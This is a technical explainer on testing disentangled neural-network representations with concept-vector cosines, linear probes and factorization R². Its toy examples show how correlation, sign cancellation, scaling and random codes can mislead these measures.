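# Cosine similarity between concept vectors and linear probe accuracy as tests of disentangled representations

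## Concepts as directions and the two measures

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers and computes its output from that list. Researchers call this list, the vector of activations at a chosen layer, a representation or embedding. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, turns a picture of a red cube into 2,048 numbers just before its final layer. None of those numbers has to stand for "red" or "cube", but changing the colour may still move the representation along some directions and changing the shape may move it along others. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

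Researchers commonly test whether representations are disentangled by measuring the mean cosine similarity between the vectors for different concepts and the accuracy of linear probes on data where every combination of concepts appears equally often. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a concept from the representation.

Both measurements start from a grid of images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, call colour a concept and red a concept value, and they describe an image by the value it takes on each concept. The vocabulary varies between papers. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call colour an attribute and red a concept. The smallest useful grid has two colours and two shapes. Suppose a network gives its four images these representations:

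| Image | Representation |
|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) |

The first number depends only on colour and the second only on shape. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and never separate concepts this cleanly, but four points are enough to work through every definition by hand. The main definition is that of the concept vector, which represents a concept value. By default, it is the average representation of the inputs with that value minus the average representation of all inputs.

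People want this diagnosis for two practical reasons. The first is that it might help them predict how a network will behave on combinations of concepts that nobody has tested. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible pairings, such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple", occur rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. If a network represents a melted apple as roughly the sum of a vector for "melted" and a vector for "apple", a classifier that learned "melted" from pictures of cheese has a fair chance of working on the apple. If the network's representation of a melted apple is unrelated to those vectors, training on cheese won't help.

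The other reason is that engineers sometimes edit a network's behaviour by adding a concept vector to a representation (steering) or by removing a concept's directions from it (erasure). Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, give the example of adding "necktie" to a picture of a face. If the necktie direction overlaps with the mustache direction, the edit may add a mustache too. The cosine between the two directions determines the size of this side effect. If it is 0.6, a step of length 1 towards "necktie" is also a step of 0.6 towards "mustache". The same worry applies to language models. Stein and colleagues note that an engineer may want to make a model more truthful without disturbing anything else.

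### Two meanings of "disentangled"

In the older and stricter usage, a representation is disentangled when each coordinate carries one concept. In 2018, Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed a widely used set of scores based on this idea in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The scores are called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute them, a researcher trains a predictor for each concept and measures how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction. Eastwood and Williams used either a Lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero) or a random forest (an average of many decision trees). According to *DCI-ES* (2022), disentanglement measures how many concepts a single coordinate captures, completeness measures how many coordinates a single concept needs, and informativeness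 is based on the prediction error.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) spells out the arithmetic of the disentanglement score. For coordinate $i$, rescale its contributions to the various concepts so that they add up to one, and take the entropy $H_i$ of the result. On a suitable scale the entropy is 0 when the coordinate matters for one concept only and 1 when it matters equally for all of them. Then weight each coordinate by its share $\rho_i$ of the total importance:

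$$D=\sum_i \rho_i\,(1-H_i)$$

The four points in the table score a perfect 1, since each coordinate serves one concept.

Rotating the four points by 45 degrees moves the red square to (0, 1.41), the red circle to (1.41, 0), the blue square to (−1.41, 0) and the blue circle to (0, −1.41). Colour now depends on the sum of the two coordinates and shape on their difference, so each coordinate contributes equally to both predictions. Disentanglement and completeness both drop from 1 to 0. Yet the distances and angles between the points stay the same, and a linear layer that comes next in the network could absorb the rotation into its weights and produce the same outputs. It is hard to see why such a rotation should count as entanglement, unless one cares about individual neurons for their own sake.

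*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposes a definition based on transformations of the world rather than on coordinates. In the paper's example, an object on a small grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and each change leaves the other two properties unaltered. Under this definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces such that each kind of transformation affects only one of them. The definition is relative to a chosen list of transformations. If position is treated as a single property, the representation needs only a position subspace and a colour subspace, and the axes within the position subspace can be rotated freely.

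A subspace may also have several dimensions, which some concepts need. Hues, for example, form a circle, since moving through the colours eventually leads back to red. Higgins and colleagues show a representation that places such a concept on a circle in two real coordinates, so that each colour change is a rotation by a fixed angle. Most of the metrics they reviewed assumed one coordinate per concept, though a metric by Ridgeway and Mozer did not. Under the definition, no representation can put rotations of a solid object about different axes in separate subspaces, because turning the object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) keeps the same definition and again leaves the dimension and basis of each subspace open.

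The mean cosine and probe accuracy address the subspace meaning of disentanglement. The vectors for all the values of a concept span its concept subspace. If every colour vector is at right angles to every shape vector, the colour and shape subspaces are orthogonal, whichever way the coordinate axes point. Rotating the four points changes neither the cosines nor the accuracy that a linear probe can reach. The two measures only loosely match the definition by Higgins and colleagues, which concerns how the representation changes when the world changes. Neither measure tests this directly, and orthogonality is a stricter requirement than independence, because independent subspaces can meet at other angles.

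### Cosines between concept vectors

The calculation begins with images for every combination of concept values, in equal numbers. Uselis and colleagues used 100 images per combination in their 2025 experiments, with properties outside the grid, such as position, free to vary. The researcher runs each image $x$ through the network, records its representation $f(x)$ at the chosen layer, and averages over the whole set to get the overall mean $\bar f$. The next step is to subtract the overall mean from every representation and average what remains by concept value. For red, with $D_{\text{red}}$ the set of red images:

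$$u_{\text{red}}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{red}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{red}}}\bigl(f(x)-\bar f\bigr)$$

Averaging isolates colour because squares and circles are equally common among the red images, so their contributions cancel. In the appendix to the 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues prove that if every representation is exactly a sum of one vector per concept, this method recovers those vectors up to a shift shared by all values of the same concept. The cancellation depends on equal counts, and in photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties tend to appear together, so the average for beards partly reflects neckties.

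In the four-point grid, the overall mean is (0, 0). The four concept vectors are the averages of the images showing each concept: (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for square and (0, −1) for circle.

Subtracting the mean matters a great deal in practice because the representations in a real network often share a large common component. If we add (10, 10) to all four points, the raw average becomes (11, 10) for red and (10, 11) for square. The cosine between these averages is 0.995, so red and square appear to have almost the same direction. Subtracting the new overall mean, (10, 10), recovers the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

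The cosine itself is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. To get a single number for a pair of concepts, Uselis and colleagues averaged the cosine in 2025 over every pairing of a value $a$ of one concept, $C_1$, with a value $b$ of the other, $C_2$:

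$$\text{mean cosine}=\frac{1}{|C_1|\,|C_2|}\sum_{a\in C_1}\sum_{b\in C_2}\cos(u_a,u_b)$$

This formula keeps the signs, so a cosine of 0.8 and a cosine of −0.8 average to zero. The same three researchers changed this in a later paper. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, take the size of each cosine before averaging:

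$$\text{mean absolute cosine}=\frac{1}{|C_1|\,|C_2|}\sum_{a\in C_1}\sum_{b\in C_2}\bigl|\cos(u_a,u_b)\bigr|$$

The mean absolute cosine is the safer default because it is zero only when every pair of vectors is orthogonal. Erogullari and colleagues define a concept's orthogonality score as one minus its average absolute cosine with all the other concepts, so 1 means full separation. All of these measures agree for the four points. Each of the two colour vectors is orthogonal to each of the two shape vectors, so all four cosines and both averages are 0.

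The averages run across concepts and leave out pairs within a concept, such as red and blue. This is because the vectors of one concept always add up to zero on balanced data, as Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove in a lemma, and nonzero vectors that add up to zero cannot all be orthogonal to one another. With only two colours, red and blue must point in opposite directions. With three colours whose vectors have equal length, the cosine between any two is −0.5. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Stein and colleagues found that colour vectors were roughly orthogonal to shape vectors but not to each other. Some papers report the similarity within a concept next to the similarity across concepts. It is a useful reference point, but a high value within a concept is not a sign of entanglement.

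Averaging is one of several ways to obtain a concept vector. Been Kim and colleagues introduced another, the concept activation vector, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). The researcher collects examples with a concept (striped things, say) and examples without it, trains a linear classifier to tell their representations apart, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. That direction separates the two groups well, but noise in the data can make it differ from the direction in which the concept moves the representation. Erogullari and colleagues therefore use as their baseline a variant that predicts the representation from the label instead of the label from the representation. With labels of +1 and −1, the least-squares solution is half the difference between the two group means, so it points the same way as the averaged concept vector. Cosines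 between classifier weights are not directly comparable with cosines between averaged vectors.

### Linear factorization and R²

Concept vectors may be orthogonal without accounting for the representation. A network might have orthogonal average directions for red and for square and still represent a red square in a way that the two directions don't predict. Linear factorization rules this out because it requires each representation to equal a sum of vectors, one for each concept. A few vectors can then generate many combinations. Uselis and colleagues illustrate this in 2026 with two concepts of 24 values each, whose 576 combinations all come from 48 vectors, one for each value.

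The score that goes with this property is the R² of factorization, the share of the variance in the representations that the sum reproduces. Write $c_i(x)$ for the value that concept $i$ takes in image $x$. Then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x \lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert f(x)-\bar f\rVert^2},\qquad \hat f(x)=\bar f+\sum_i u_{c_i(x)}$$

The numerator adds up the squared errors of the reconstruction, and the denominator adds up the total spread around the mean. Uselis and colleagues (2025) report R² alongside the mean cosine. They write the reconstruction as only the sum of concept vectors, but when the vectors are centred, the overall mean must be added back, as it is above and in a lemma in their appendix. For the four points, red plus square gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), the exact representation of the red square. The other three points are also reconstructed exactly, so R² is 1.

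A low R² is harder to interpret than a high one. If the images also vary in position and the network represents position, that variation counts as error, even when the contributions of colour and shape add perfectly. A large pretrained model represents much besides the two concepts under study, so in 2025 Uselis and colleagues computed the score only for networks they had trained themselves. In 2026 they found a way to include pretrained models. They first project the representations onto the directions that linear probes for the concepts use, which discards most of the unrelated variation. They then whiten the data, rescaling it so that every remaining direction has the same variance.

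Whitening guards against the opposite error, an R² that is too high. In one of their toy examples, the representation contains no information about the second concept, yet R² is 0.991 because the first concept accounts for nearly all of the variance. After whitening, R² falls to 0.564. R² values from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the same three people wrote both.

### Linear probes on balanced data

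Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, to find out what each layer of a network makes available to a linear classifier. Training a probe leaves the network's weights unchanged. A probe for concept $i$ has a weight vector $w_{i,j}$ and an offset $b_{i,j}$ for each value $j$ of the concept. Given a representation $z$, it computes the score $w_{i,j}\cdot z+b_{i,j}$ for each value and predicts the value with the highest score. A concept is decodable by a given kind of probe if a probe of that kind can predict it.

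To get the number that goes beside the cosine, a researcher trains one probe per concept on representations from the full grid, tests every probe on fresh images that again cover the full grid, and averages the results over the $k$ concepts:

$$\text{probe accuracy}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{test images on which probe } i \text{ is right}}{\text{all test images}}$$

If a concept has $n$ equally common values, guessing gives an accuracy of $1/n$, so a probe accuracy of 60% is poor for two colours, where chance is 50%, but strong for ten digits, where chance is 10%.

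On the four points, a colour probe that uses only the sign of the first coordinate is always right, as is a shape probe that uses only the sign of the second, so the average accuracy is 100%. But a linear probe can't decode every property of these points. The property "red square or blue circle" holds for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no straight line separates those two points from the other two, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four correctly. A small neural network used as the probe would classify all four correctly, because the information is in the representation. Researchers prefer linear probes because a flexible enough probe could decode almost anything, which would make the test uninformative.

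This accuracy is easy to confuse with accuracy on held-out combinations, where the researcher trains the probe on some pairings of values and tests it on others. Uselis and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately. For decodability, they pool pairings from the network's training data with pairings that were left out of it, so that the probe gets examples of every pairing. Their separate score on unseen pairings measures whether what a classifier learned from some pairings carries over to others. It does carry over in the four-point grid. If the colour probe is trained without any blue circles, the boundary with the widest margin between the red points and the one remaining blue point is still the vertical line through zero, so the blue circle falls on the blue side. In a less orderly representation, a concept can be perfectly decodable from the full grid and still fail this test.

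"Balanced" has two meanings in this literature. Balanced data contains every combination of concept values equally often. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracies on each class. Suppose 90 of 100 test images are red and 10 are blue. A probe that always predicts "red" has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the average of 100% on red images and 0% on blue ones. On balanced data, ordinary and balanced accuracy are equal because the classes are the same size.

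Balanced accuracy is not a substitute for balanced data, however. Suppose a dataset contains 50 red squares and 50 blue circles, and a network's representation encodes shape but not colour. A colour probe can still score 100% by predicting "red" for squares and "blue" for circles. Its balanced accuracy is also 100%, because the two colours are equally common. If red circles and blue squares are added to the test set so that all four combinations are equally common, the same probe is right half the time, no better than chance.

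## What the arithmetic of the two measures allows

Except where a paper is named, this section uses elementary algebra on small examples like the four-point grid to work out what the mean cosine and the probe accuracy can detect. Both measures can reach their ideal values on a representation with no useful structure, and either one can give a poor value on a representation that keeps colour and shape apart.

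### Concepts that occur together

In the dataset of red squares and blue circles, a colour probe could succeed by using shape. Weaker correlations also distort both measures. Let $a$ be colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and $b$ be shape (+1 for square, −1 for circle), so that the network in the four-point grid represents an image as $(a, b)$. Suppose the two colours are equally common, as are the two shapes, and the correlation between $a$ and $b$ is $r$. With $r = 0.5$, a set of 200 images contains 75 red squares, 75 blue circles, 25 red circles and 25 blue squares.

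The overall mean is still (0, 0). Among the 100 red images, the first coordinate is always 1 and the second averages (75 − 25)/100 = 0.5, so the estimated vector for red is (1, 0.5). By the same reasoning, the estimated vector for square is (0.5, 1). For a general $r$ the two vectors are $(1, r)$ and $(r, 1)$, and

$$\cos(u_{\text{red}},u_{\text{square}})=\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

At $r = 0.5$ the cosine similarity is 0.8, even though the network represents colour and shape on perpendicular axes. A colour probe that uses only shape is correct whenever $a$ and $b$ agree, which is in a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of the images. On balanced data it is correct half the time.

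| Correlation $r$ | Estimated cosine | Colour probe that reads only shape, on the same data | The same probe on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 95% | 50% |

The cosine is very sensitive to small imbalances. A correlation of 0.1, which few people would notice in a collection of photographs, raises it from 0 to 0.2.

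Correlation can also make overlapping concepts look orthogonal. If the true vectors for red and square have length 1 and cosine $c$, the numerator of the estimated cosine becomes $2r + c(1+r^2)$. With $r = 0.5$ and $c = -0.8$, it is zero. A network in which the vectors for red and circle have a cosine of 0.8 therefore looks disentangled on data where red objects tend to be square.

When every combination has images, the researcher can easily fix this by averaging the representations within each combination, then averaging those averages with equal weight. Red becomes the midpoint of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which is (1, 0) whatever the counts. When some combinations are missing, the researcher has to solve a system of equations for the vectors instead. Uselis and colleagues did this in 2026 for ImageNet-AO, a collection of pictures that each come with an adjective and a noun. They kept the 80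 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, which left 3,243 images and many empty combinations. They then solved for all 160 vectors at once, so that each image's adjective vector and noun vector add up as nearly as possible to its representation. The data determine only 159 of the 160 vectors independently, because adding the same vector to every noun and subtracting it from every adjective leaves all the sums unchanged. The method assumes that representations are sums, so its values for missing combinations are only guesses where that assumption fails.

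### Signs that cancel

Even with balanced data, the signed mean cosine, the version Uselis and colleagues printed in 2025, can be 0 when the vectors of different concepts are not orthogonal. With two colours, the vectors for red and blue are $p$ and $-p$, because the vectors of one concept add up to zero. With two shapes, the vectors are $q$ and $-q$. If the cosine between $p$ and $q$ is $c$, the four cosines across the concepts are $c$, $-c$, $-c$ and $c$. Their mean is 0 even if colour and shape lie along the same line. The mean absolute cosine is $|c|$, the correct value.

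With more values per concept, the cancellation is no longer automatic, but it remains strong. Dividing each vector by its length and collecting terms turns the signed mean into a single dot product:

$$\text{signed mean}=\Bigl(\frac{1}{|C_1|}\sum_{a\in C_1}\frac{u_a}{\lVert u_a\rVert}\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\frac{1}{|C_2|}\sum_{b\in C_2}\frac{u_b}{\lVert u_b\rVert}\Bigr)$$

If a concept's centred vectors all have the same length, they still average to zero after being scaled to length 1, so the signed mean cosine with any other concept is zero. Suppose instead that the lengths differ, with three colours at 2, −0.9 and −1.1 on one axis and three shapes at the same positions on that axis. Scaled to length 1, each set becomes +1, −1 and −1, with an average of −1/3. The signed mean cosine is therefore only 1/9, or about 0.11, although the two concepts share an axis and their mean absolute cosine is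 1.

It is unclear how far this affects the 2025 results. Uselis and colleagues treated values below 0.1 as a sign of strong orthogonality, and their appendix never mentions an absolute value. But they also reported that orthogonality improves as networks train on more combinations. A signed mean would tend to be near zero from the start, so an improvement is easier to explain if they averaged absolute values.

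### Accurate probes with overlapping vectors, and the reverse

Now suppose a network represents each image as $(a+b,\ b)$. The red square moves to (2, 1), the red circle to (0, −1), the blue square to (0, 1) and the blue circle to (−2, −1). The vector for red is (1, 0), the vector for square is (1, 1), and the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. Both probes are still perfect, because the shape probe uses the second coordinate and the colour probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The R² of factorization is still 1, since each point is exactly a colour vector plus a shape vector.

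After any invertible linear map of the representation, a probe can adjust its weights to make the same predictions, but the angles between concept vectors may change to almost anything. For example, if the network computes $(a+kb,\ b)$, the cosine between the concept vectors for $a$ and $b$ is $k/\sqrt{1+k^2}$. At $k = 10$ the cosine is 0.995, and the probes are still perfect.

They are perfect because the example contains no noise. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every coordinate, the colour probe is right 84% of the time on the original grid, where red and blue sit at +1 and −1. At $k = 10$, a colour probe that cancels out shape has to subtract ten times the second coordinate, which brings in ten times that coordinate's noise, and its accuracy falls to 54%. Overlap therefore lowers accuracy, but how much depends on the noise. On clean synthetic images the drop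 may be too small to see.

Conversely, concept vectors can be orthogonal even when a linear probe barely beats chance. Suppose the colours lie at +0.1 and −0.1 on one axis and the shapes at +0.1 and −0.1 on another, again with noise of standard deviation 1. The cosine between the true concept vectors is 0, but the best colour probe is right only 54% of the time, because a normally distributed quantity with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 is positive that often. The cosine doesn't reflect this weak separation because it divides out the lengths of the vectors. A table of cosines is easier to interpret if it also gives those lengths relative to the spread of the data.

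It would be natural to conclude that the two measures cover for each other, so that a representation with a cosine of 0 and a probe accuracy of 100% must be disentangled. A third coordinate is enough to break that conclusion. Let the network represent each image as $(a,\ b,\ ab)$:

| Image | Representation |
|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1, −1) |
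| Blue circle | (−1, −1, 1) |

The third coordinate averages to zero for every colour and every shape, so the concept vectors are the same as in the original grid, apart from an extra zero, and their cosine is 0. The probes can ignore the third coordinate and score 100%. But the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the red square is no closer to the red circle than to the blue circle. The three coordinates have equal variance, and the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector accounts for only two of them, so R² is 2/3.

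A colour probe trained without blue circles behaves differently in the two representations. In the original grid, the boundary with the widest margin put the missing blue circle on the correct side. Here, the widest-margin probe computes $2z_1 - z_2 + z_3 + 1$ and predicts red when the result is positive. It correctly classifies the training images, giving +3 for both red images and −3 for the blue square. For the blue circle it gives −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so it wrongly predicts red. Balanced probe accuracy and cosine are identical in the two representations, but the widest-margin probe classifies the new combination correctly only in the original grid.

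Larger grids leave even more room for this. Uselis and colleagues constructed representations in two and three dimensions on which linear probes for two concepts make no errors, with R² as low as 0.32. The probes' decision boundaries divide the space into cells, one for each combination of concept values, and perfect accuracy requires only that each point fall somewhere in its own cell. The paper also shows that adding more values per concept does not force the points into a regular arrangement, because the extra boundaries can make some cells arbitrarily thin without causing any errors.

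### Overlap that an average hides

The examples so far give each concept one axis. When concepts have many values and occupy subspaces of several dimensions, averaging over pairs of vectors can hide an overlap. For example, colour and shape might each have 20 values, with vectors in the plus and minus directions of ten perpendicular axes. Nine of the shape axes are perpendicular to every colour axis, but the tenth is also a colour axis. Of the 400 pairs of a colour and a shape, four lie on the shared axis and have an absolute cosine of 1. The other 396 have a cosine of 0, so the mean absolute cosine is 4/400 = 0.01.

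Removing the shape subspace from this representation also deletes the difference between two of the colours, although a reader who sees 0.01 would reasonably assume that the concepts have nothing in common.

If the two concepts share all ten axes, the colour and shape subspaces are identical, but only 40 of the 400 pairs have an absolute cosine of 1, and the average absolute cosine is 0.1. No single average corresponds to complete overlap, because the average also depends on how the vectors are spread within the subspace. It is 1 for two concepts that share a single line. It is close to $2/\pi$, or 0.64, for two concepts whose values form evenly spaced circles in the same plane, like months and hours. For directions scattered at random in the same ten-dimensional subspace, it averages about 0.26.

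Principal angles avoid the problem because they compare the subspaces themselves and don't depend on which vectors span them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in the first subspace and any direction in the second. Each later angle is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to the pairs already found, until one of the subspaces runs out of dimensions. If the columns of a matrix $Q_1$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first subspace, and the columns of $Q_2$ do the same for the second, the singular values of $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The two concepts that share one axis out of ten have one principal angle of 0° and nine of 90°. For the two that share everything, all ten angles are 0°.

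Some interpretability work already compares whole subspaces. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. For questions about months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, they trained separate searches for the subspace that carries a given variable. The best subspaces had eight dimensions for months and weekdays and sixteen for hours and sums. With subspaces that large, a list of cosines between single vectors would have been hard to read. They instead measured the overlap between subspaces, and found that the overlap for the same variable in different tasks peaks in similar layers.

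Principal angles can also mislead, because the first one is a minimum over many directions and so falls below 90° even for unrelated subspaces. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions typically have a first principal angle with a cosine of roughly 0.2, far above the average cosine between random vectors.

### Chance levels

Any cosine needs a comparison with what unrelated vectors would produce. Fix one unit vector in $d$ dimensions and pick another at random, with all directions equally likely. Turning the coordinate system so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis makes the cosine equal to the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average square of $1/d$. In high dimensions each coordinate follows nearly a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and the average size of a normally distributed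 quantity with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. This gives

$$\text{average }|\cos|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

Two directions chosen independently at random have an expected absolute cosine of 0.029 in the 768 dimensions of a mid-sized CLIP model and 0.018 in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50. A mean absolute cosine of 0.03 in a 768-dimensional representation is therefore no evidence that training separated two concepts.

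The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is far from true in networks. If the representations vary mainly along a few directions, the concept vectors mostly lie in the span of those directions, and the relevant $d$ is closer to the number of those directions than to the number of coordinates. An untrained network is therefore a better baseline. Uselis and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.32 for one, about eleven times the value for random directions in 768 dimensions.

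Small samples also push cosines towards the chance level, especially for concepts that the network represents weakly. Suppose each of 768 coordinates has noise of standard deviation 1, and a researcher estimates the colour and shape vectors from 10,000 balanced images. The noise in each estimated vector has a length of about $\sqrt{768/10{,}000}$, or 0.28. If the true vectors have a length of 0.1, as in the weak example above, the estimates are mostly noise, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. Even if the true vectors were identical, the estimated cosine would be only about $0.01/(0.01+0.077)$, or 0.12.

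### Orthogonality from random vectors

The strongest argument for reading orthogonality as a sign of compositional structure comes from Theorem 3.1 of Stein and colleagues. In this report's terms, it concerns one concept with $l$ values and another with $l'$ values. The theorem assumes that the representation $v_{ij}$ of each combination $(i, j)$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ coordinates. For large $d$, with high probability, vectors for values of different concepts are nearly orthogonal, while at least one pair of vectors within each concept is not nearly orthogonal.

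Stein and colleagues had seen this pattern in the measured concept vectors of pretrained models, and they describe the theorem as a proof, in a generalized setting, that the pattern is necessary for concepts to compose. In a corollary, they also conclude that each $v_{ij}$ is approximately a combination of its two concept vectors. If so, orthogonality across concepts and additive structure would occur together.

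The problem is that the proof assumes the vectors for different combinations are independent draws, so the vector for a red sphere is unrelated to the vector for a red cube or a blue sphere. A network would produce such vectors if it assigned each combination an arbitrary code. A short calculation shows that the theorem's conclusion still follows.

In high dimensions, every $v_{ij}$ has a squared length close to $d$, and the dot product of two different ones is small by comparison. The vector for value $i$ of the first concept is the average of $v_{i1},\dots,v_{il'}$ minus the overall mean. The vector for value $j$ of the second concept is the average of $v_{1j},\dots,v_{lj}$ minus the overall mean. Multiplying out their dot product gives four terms, each close to $d/(ll')$ in size:

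$$u_i\cdot u'_j\approx\frac{d}{l\,l'}\,(1-1-1+1)=0$$

The first 1 comes from $v_{ij}$, the only vector that the two averages have in common. The other three come from subtracting the mean. For two values $i$ and $k$ of the same concept, the averages share no vector, so the first term is 0 and the total is $-d/(ll')$. Each $u_i$ has a squared length of about $d(l-1)/(ll')$. The cosine is therefore

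$$\cos(u_i,u_k)\approx-\frac{1}{l-1}$$

So balanced averaging and centring make even vectors with no structure orthogonal across concepts and give them a clearly negative cosine within each concept, −0.5 for three values, regardless of what the network learned. With three colours and three shapes, as in the synthetic images that Stein and colleagues used, orderly averages and arbitrary codes produce the same table of cosines.

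The tetrahedron is the smallest member of this family. Independent random vectors in high dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, as its corners are. Linear probes are perfect on them too, provided the representation has enough dimensions, because a linear classifier can separate such points into any groups whatever. Only the R² of factorization tells them apart from sums. After centring, the $ll'$ points spread equally over $ll'-1$ directions, and the concept vectors account for $l-1$ directions plus $l'-1$ directions, so

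$$R^2=\frac{l+l'-2}{l\,l'-1}$$

| Values per concept | Cosine across concepts | Cosine within a concept | Probe accuracy | R² of factorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.11 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 24 | 0 | −0.04 | 100% | 0.08 |

Even R² is a weak test on a small grid, since three colours and three shapes produce a value of 0.5 by chance.

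The table also contradicts the corollary. The corollary's proof shows that $v_{ij}$ has a nonzero cosine with its own two concept vectors and a near-zero cosine with the others. It then treats those two vectors as enough to reconstruct $v_{ij}$, which a nonzero cosine does not guarantee. With ten values per concept, the two vectors account for only about 18% of the squared length of $v_{ij}$, and the other 82% lies outside their span.

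A second theorem in the appendix of the same paper starts from orthogonality and tries to derive composition. Suppose the vector for red ranks every red image above every image that isn't red, judged by cosine, and the vector for sphere does the same for spheres. If the two vectors are orthogonal, the theorem says, then their sum ranks red spheres above everything else. A small example contradicts it:

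| Image | Cosine with red | Cosine with sphere | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Red cube | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Blue sphere | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Blue cube | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Both rankings are perfect, as the theorem requires, but the red cube and the blue sphere have higher total scores than the red sphere. The proof assumes that a red sphere outscores every other image on both concepts. It does outscore the blue cube, which lacks both properties, but it need not score higher on redness than a red cube does. The proof needs "red" to contribute the same amount whatever the shape, which linear factorization requires but orthogonality doesn't.

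A low cosine still rules out representations like $(a+b,\ b)$, in which the average effect of shape runs partly along the colour axis. It does not show whether red has the same effect on a cube as on a sphere.

### Means, probe weights and scale

Probe weights and averaged vectors can give different cosines because an averaged vector describes how the representation moves when the concept changes, while a probe's weights describe how to predict the concept from the representation. That includes cancelling variation that would interfere with the prediction. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in 2014.

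Suppose a network represents an image as $(a+n,\ n,\ b+n)$, where $a$ encodes colour, $b$ encodes shape, and $n$ is a large, irrelevant quantity such as background brightness. On balanced data, taking averages removes $n$, so the colour vector is (1, 0, 0), the shape vector is (0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0. A good colour probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1, 0), and a good shape probe has weights (0, −1, 1). The cosine between the two probes is 0.5. Both use the second coordinate, which contains no information about colour or shape, to subtract the background.

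In the representation $(a+b,\ b)$, the sign of the cosine depends on whether the concept vectors are averages or probe weights. The averaged vectors for red and square have a cosine of 0.71, while the probe weights, (1, −1) for colour and (0, 1) for shape, have a cosine of −0.71.

Even once the kind of concept vector is fixed, the cosine depends on the scale of each coordinate, which the network's outputs may not determine. If a linear layer follows the representation, we can multiply the second coordinate by 10 and divide the layer's weights on it by 10 without changing any output. For the representation $(a+b,\ b)$, this changes the shape vector from (1, 1) to (1, 10), and its cosine with the colour vector falls from 0.71 to 0.10. Dividing the coordinate by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 instead raises the cosine to 0.995, again with the same outputs.

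*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses recommender systems that give every user and every item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one dimension of all the user vectors by a number and dividing the same dimension of all the item vectors by it leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosine between two items. Whether this matters in practice depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers small during training. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, all such scalings satisfy the training objective equally well. With as many dimensions as items, one of them makes every item orthogonal to every other. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, though the paper leaves open whether the resulting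 cosines are the most meaningful ones.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. The cosine similarities between items differed greatly across three reasonable scalings of the same trained 50-dimensional model. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem lies in the training rather than the cosine. It proves that the freedom to rescale disappears when the model must keep all its vectors at length 1, and it argues that cosines are unreliable only when the training objective leaves angles unconstrained. This is convincing for models such as CLIP, which compares images and captions by cosine, so training acts directly on the angles of the final representation. It is less convincing for a layer in the middle of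 a network, or for a classifier that applies unrestricted weights to its last layer. Training usually settles on some scale there too, but the cosine then partly depends on the optimizer and the penalty.

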